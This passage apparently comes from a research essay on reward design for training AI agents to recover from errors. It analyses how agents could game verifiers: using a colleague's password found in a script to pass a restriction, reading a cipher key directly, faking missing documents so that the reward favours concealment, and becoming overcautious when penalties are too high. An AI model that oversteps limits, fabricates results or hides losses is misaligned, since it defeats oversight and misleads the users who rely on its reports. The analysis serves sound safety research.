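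A reward for admissions could bring back the cleaning agent's trick if misbehaving and confessing earned more reward than behaving well. An honest report that nothing went wrong should earn the same reward as an honest admission, but the judge's errors could make the rewards unequal. Suppose the judge accepts every true admission but wrongly rejects one in ten honest reports that nothing went wrong. Good behaviour would then earn an average reward of 0.9, while confessed misbehaviour would earn 1. If that reward also reinforced the main answer, it would encourage the model to misbehave. Applying the reward only to the report prevents this, much as SCoRe protects the first answer by crediting each attempt with only its own reward.

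The judge needs evidence beyond the confession. *Intelligent Agents* warns that an agent scored on its own opinion of its performance could get a perfect score by deluding itself. A model also can't confess to an error it hasn't noticed, and agents in the CUA-Recovery test missed most of their hidden errors. The method suits cases like the deleted documents, where the agent knew what it had done.

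### Does practice at recovery push agents past limits?

Recovery training teaches an agent to keep going after something fails. An error denying access looks much like an error from a mistyped command, but someone may have restricted access on purpose. Suppose the sales agent can't open the order database and finds a colleague's password in an old script. Using the password would produce the right totals, and a verifier that checked only the totals would reward the agent.

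Xie and colleagues partly guard against this by filtering out example repairs that break a constraint in the task. A language model reviewed suspicious repairs. For each violation, it had to quote the constraint word for word and ignore anything the failed agent had already done wrong. It also had to judge repairs that the verifier had passed, since a successful repair can still break the rules.

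The filter covers only constraints that the task states, so it would allow the borrowed password unless the instructions had ruled it out. It also applies only to the example repairs. In the reinforcement learning stage, a repair that breaks a constraint earns the same reward as one that obeys it if the verifier passes both. Xie and colleagues don't report how many repairs the filter removed or whether the trained agent broke constraints more often than the original.

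The other case of gaming that Ivison and colleagues found shows that an agent can justify ignoring a limit even without a reward for recovery. The agent was supposed to work out a cipher's key by analysing the cipher's behaviour, but it read the key directly from the program. It wrote that this was cheating and needed fixing, but then decided that the instructions didn't forbid it and submitted the solution, which scored zero.

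Neither Ivison and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues traced such behaviour to a reward for recovery or tested for a link, so the concern is plausible but unproven. Researchers could test it directly by giving agents tasks that the agents can finish only by crossing a stated limit, and comparing how often they cross it before and after recovery training.

### Errors that cannot be undone

Recovery training usually assumes that the agent can still complete the task, but sometimes it can't, as with the deleted documents. In ReTerm, a teacher that reported that the source files were missing would have failed the verifier, and Xie and colleagues would have discarded its attempt. The student therefore sees no examples of stopping to report a loss.

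Reinforcement learning could make this worse. ReTerm makes 16 attempts from each saved failure, and Xie and colleagues describe no check that the task is still possible from there. If the source documents are gone, every honest attempt earns 0. If one attempt creates convincing fake documents and passes, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242, so that attempt gets an advantage of +3.87 and each honest attempt gets −0.26. Training would then strongly reinforce the concealment. Accio Team found the same problem with impossible tasks, except that here the agent's own earlier attempt made the task impossible.

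A designer could run a known solution from each saved state and discard the states where it fails. The designer could instead keep those states and reward the agent for truthfully reporting that the task is no longer possible. That reward has to be limited to damage that existed when the attempt began. Otherwise, an agent facing a hard task could delete files the task requires and collect the reward for reporting the loss.

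Prevention matters more when repair is impossible. *Intelligent Agents* makes a similar point about crossing a busy road: a rational agent looks first, because looking improves its expected result. Suppose a step has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a check beforehand would catch 80% of those errors. If the agent can later repair a share $\rho$ of the errors it makes, the check raises its chance of completing the task by

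$$0.05 \times 0.8 \times (1-\rho).$$

That is 0.8 percentage points when the agent can repair 80% of its errors, and 4 points when it can repair none. A completion reward gives the agent five times as much reason to check before an irreversible action as before one where it can repair 80% of its errors. But the agent learns to do this only if it meets irreversible actions in training. If it can nearly always try again, it has little reason to be careful the first time. In one such setting, completion-only training made single program submissions worse.

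The completion reward also leaves out the harm done if the sales manager acts on wrong totals before a correction arrives. Potential-based shaping doesn't solve this, because the agent would regain all the reward it lost through the error once it sent the correction. For an irreversible action, the designer should penalize the harm when it happens and not reverse the penalty later.

The size of the penalty then determines how cautious the agent becomes. Suppose a correct email earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one a penalty of $h$. If the agent has a 20% chance of being wrong, sending the email earns an average of $0.8 - 0.2h$, so when $h$ is above 4, the agent does better by not sending anything. That is sensible if a wrong email would do that much harm, but too high a penalty teaches the agent to avoid useful work.

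Changing the environment is often simpler than finding the right penalty. If the software keeps copies of deleted files and holds each email for a few minutes before sending it, the agent can repair some errors that would otherwise be permanent.
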